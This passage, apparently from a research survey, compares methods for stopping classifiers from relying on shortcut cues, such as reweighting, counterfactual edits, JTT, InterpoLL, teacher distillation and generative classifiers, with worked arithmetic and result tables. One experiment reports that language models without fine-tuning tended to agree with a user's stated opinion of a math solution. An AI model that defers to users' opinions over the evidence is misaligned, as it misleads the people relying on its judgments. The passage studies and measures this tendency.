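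However, exact balance isn't always necessary. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that last-layer retraining kept its worst-group accuracy with unequal groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better results than GroupDRO with fewer group labels.

### Editing a known cue

A developer who knows the cue but has no labels for it may still be able to edit it. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the cue changed and the label kept. If every example in A gains a copy with $s$ reversed, $s$ matches the label half the time and its weight falls to zero. Randomising $s$ in only half the examples leaves it matching the label 72.5% of the time, but reduces its weight to 0.97, which is low enough for $c$ to outweigh it.

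Editing can also happen at test time, with no retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one version $x_s$ of the input for each value of the cue and average the classifier's predictions $M$:

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s\,M(x_s)$$

For an input with $c=+1$, the best predictor for domain A gives the label $+1$ a probability of 99.1% when $s=+1$ and 23.0% when $s=-1$, for an average of 61%. With $c=-1$, the average is 39%. Decisions based on the average follow $c$, so accuracy is 85% in both domains, although 61% understates the true confidence.

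Matton and colleagues prove that this works for any fixed weights if the cue and the core content are independent given the label. Changing the cue then shifts the log-odds by a constant, so the average ranks inputs in the same order as the best classifier that ignores the cue. For the probabilities to be correct too, each weight must equal the fraction of training examples with that core content that had that cue value. In the example, these weights are 0.815 and 0.185, which make the average exactly 85%. They estimate the weights from the probability that the language model gives each edited text, and use equal weights if any of three label-free checks fails.

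The method was tested on six language models and two tasks. In the first task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the second, the models decided from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. In the training data, one cue value was linked to one class 95% of the time, and the test data reversed the link.

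| AUROC on the reversed test data | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original input | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Cue removed | 0.659 | 0.919 |
| Average over edits | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Original input, model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Most of the gain came from removing the cue. The table covers models fine-tuned to predict the text as well as the label. When models were fine-tuned to predict only the label, as classifiers usually are, averaging scored 0.676 on mathematics, well below the 0.791 of balanced training. Models with no fine-tuning scored 0.113 on mathematics, so they already tended to agree with the user. Averaging raised their score to 0.609.

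The developer has to know the cue and all its values, and the editor must change only the cue. The proof also requires each cue value to occur with both labels in the training data.

A verbal description of possible cues is much weaker information. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues used a language model to generate words describing misleading features, such as "in the mountains". They fine-tuned a network that matches images with captions, and penalised changes in how it responded to captions containing those words. On Waterbirds, which neither network had trained on, worst-group accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 27.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty discourages new reliance on the background but preserves any that the pretrained network already had, which may be why the score is still low.

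When conflicting examples are scarce, edited examples can be more useful than group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared GroupDRO and last-layer retraining with several methods based on explanations of the model's decisions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method and the only one that did not need group labels. It generates edited images that change the model's prediction and adds them to the training data.

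### Edits that are incomplete or wrong

A developer may miss some shortcuts, and an automatic editor may damage the core feature. Alavi analyses both problems in the model that sums log-odds weights.

Suppose domain A also has a shortcut $t$, which matches the label 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20. When $c$ and $t$ are right and $s$ is wrong, the total is $1.73-2.94+2.20=0.99$, so the classifier is correct. Editing away $t$ leaves $1.73-2.94=-1.21$, and the classifier gets the example wrong. Removing one shortcut can therefore make another more harmful. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, though accuracy in particular groups can fall.

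The second problem is that the editor may change the core feature $c$ while the training data keeps the old label. If this happens in a fraction $\delta$ of the edited examples, $c$ matches the label in only $0.85-0.7\delta$ of them. Suppose the edits remove $s$ but miss another shortcut that matches the label 75% of the time. Once $\delta$ exceeds 14%, that shortcut is more reliable than $c$ in the edited data, and the classifier fails whenever the shortcut is misleading. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit on $\delta$ is 50%, the point at which $c$ matches the label only half the time.

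The limit can be much lower in real data. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Editing only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%. After seeing this result, Alavi revised the formula to allow for unequal class sizes, which gave a limit of 3%.

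Alavi's procedure, PEEL, proposes edits, checks a random sample of them for damage, and keeps those that change the classifier's score more than irrelevant edits do. The table below gives worst-group accuracy for a version that draws its proposals from the classifier's mistakes. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
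|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

Exact edits beat both methods that use group labels, but they came from a library built for these benchmarks, so PEEL only had to choose among them. Generated edits did worse than at least one of those methods on four of the five datasets. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type, so the image editor was the main weakness.

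The results were weaker on text. Training on all twelve available kinds of rewriting raised accuracy on a test of misleading sentence pairs from 59.0% to 64.7%, and selecting among the rewrites did no better.

### Learning from hard examples

Some methods try to find the conflicting examples without shortcut labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then gives extra weight to the examples that model got wrong. In Alavi's comparison, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% on UrbanCars but lowered it from 34.1% to 26.6% on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. JTT still used group labels in its validation data in that comparison.

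Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, mix hard examples into easy ones instead. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small model and treats its mistakes as the hard examples. For each easy example $x_i$, it picks a hard example $x_j$ with the same label and trains the classifier on a blend of their representations:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,h(x_i)+\lambda\,h(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

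If the small model follows $s$ in domain A, $s$ is right in every easy example and wrong in every hard one. Blending then multiplies the value of $s$ by $1-2\lambda$, which averages one half, so the shortcut becomes weaker but does not disappear. The core cue is right in 85% of both kinds of example, so it usually keeps its full value.

On three tasks that compare pairs of sentences, average out-of-distribution accuracy was 50.7% for standard training, 62.2% for JTT, 63.2% for GroupDRO and 67.1% for InterpoLL. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. InterpoLL also raised average accuracy on new domains from 69.3% to 72.4% without using data from them.

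The examples a small model gets wrong can include mislabelled ones as well as informative ones. When Korakakis and colleagues made 5% of the training labels wrong, InterpoLL scored 64.8% in distribution on MultiNLI, while standard training scored 41.8%. This suggests that InterpoLL tolerates label errors. However, the standard model had scored 84.9% with clean labels, and such a large drop from so little noise is surprising, so the result needs replication.

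### Specialist teachers

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a teacher network on a small set of images without the shortcut. They then train a student network on the larger, biased dataset, with an extra penalty when its predictions differ from the teacher's. These predictions come from probes on the intermediate layers, so the teacher influences the student's features as well as its final answer.

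In one test, a small square marked the diagnosis in 95% of the training X-rays. Boland and colleagues measured the gap in the share of sick patients detected between images where the square was helpful and images where it was misleading. The gap was 0.91 for standard training, 0.98 for GroupDRO, 0.95 for JTT and 0.09 for the student. The researchers did not tune GroupDRO or JTT for this data. In a separate test where the square matched every diagnosis, the gap was 0.66 when the teacher guided only the final output and 0.08 when it also guided five intermediate layers.

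The student's data needs no shortcut labels, but the teacher needs a clean, class-balanced set. Boland and colleagues used 20% of the data for this, and still saw some benefit with 5%, which was 56 skin images. They had added most of the shortcuts themselves, so clean images were easy to obtain. If the shortcut were already in the data, someone would have to recognise it to exclude it, or collect the teacher's images elsewhere.

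### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input given the label, and chooses the class with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. For text, Li and colleagues train a language model on texts that each begin with a class marker. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker and pick the class whose marker makes the text most probable.

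A generative classifier models the whole input, so it has to keep learning after the shortcut predicts the label. This avoids gradient starvation but doesn't change which cues are informative. In domain A, a perfect generative model has $p(c,s\mid y)=p(c\mid y)\,p(s\mid y)$, and Bayes' rule gives the cues the same weights as before. Any advantage must therefore come from how the model learns from limited data.

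Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and found an advantage on all five benchmarks. Accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8%, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. On CivilComments, the only text benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The image classifiers were also impractically slow because they had to denoise each image many times for every class.

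Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion for text. They rewrote film reviews so that positive ones usually sounded like young people's slang and negative ones like Shakespeare. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, a generative version of GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. On CivilComments, the generative model was also worse at every size:

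| Worst-group accuracy | 3 million weights | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label predicted after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The zero is not evidence of a shortcut, because that model had probably learned nothing useful. Its average accuracy and F1 score are what a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. The other sizes are better evidence, although each text model had only one random seed. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining.

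Class balance may explain part of the disagreement on CivilComments. Li and colleagues chose their models by accuracy averaged over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues used an F1 score weighted towards the much larger harmless class. A classifier that flags more comments can gain accuracy on groups of toxic comments but lose accuracy on average, and Li and colleagues report this pattern. Comparing how the models rank comments within each group would separate this effect from the effect of better features.

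The two studies also disagree on artificial data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a classic linear generative method beat logistic regression when the core feature varied little within each class, but lost when it varied more. Kasa and colleagues compared small neural networks of nearly equal size, and the generative one had lower worst-group accuracy throughout. They argue that the linear method had an unfair advantage because its assumptions closely matched the data. Together, these results make a generative classifier worth testing, especially on images, but give little reason to expect it to avoid shortcuts in text.

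### With data from one narrow domain

A developer with data from only one narrow source has no second domain to align with it. The remaining alternatives depend on whether any training examples contradict the shortcut, as 500 of 10,000 do in domain A.

| Method | Some examples contradict the shortcut | None do |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO or balanced sampling | Works if someone labels the shortcut | Fails, because the conflicting groups are empty |
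| JTT or InterpoLL | Can work, but may find only the strongest shortcut | Fails, because a model that follows the shortcut makes no mistakes |
| Edited training examples | Works if someone can identify and change the cue | Can still work, because the edits create conflicting examples |
| Test-time edits | Works if someone can identify and change the cue | Uncertain, because the proof no longer applies |
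| Specialist teacher | Works if the source contains enough clean examples | Needs clean examples from elsewhere |
| Generative classifier | Uncertain | Uncertain, and a perfect model would still follow the shortcut |

Editing the training data is the most promising option when every prompt from a source has the same label. The developer could rewrite malicious and harmless prompts into the same set of formats, so that format no longer predicts the class. Both classes need rewriting, because if a language model rewrites only one, its style becomes a new shortcut. Rewriting cannot add missing topics or types of attack, so the developer needs new data for those.
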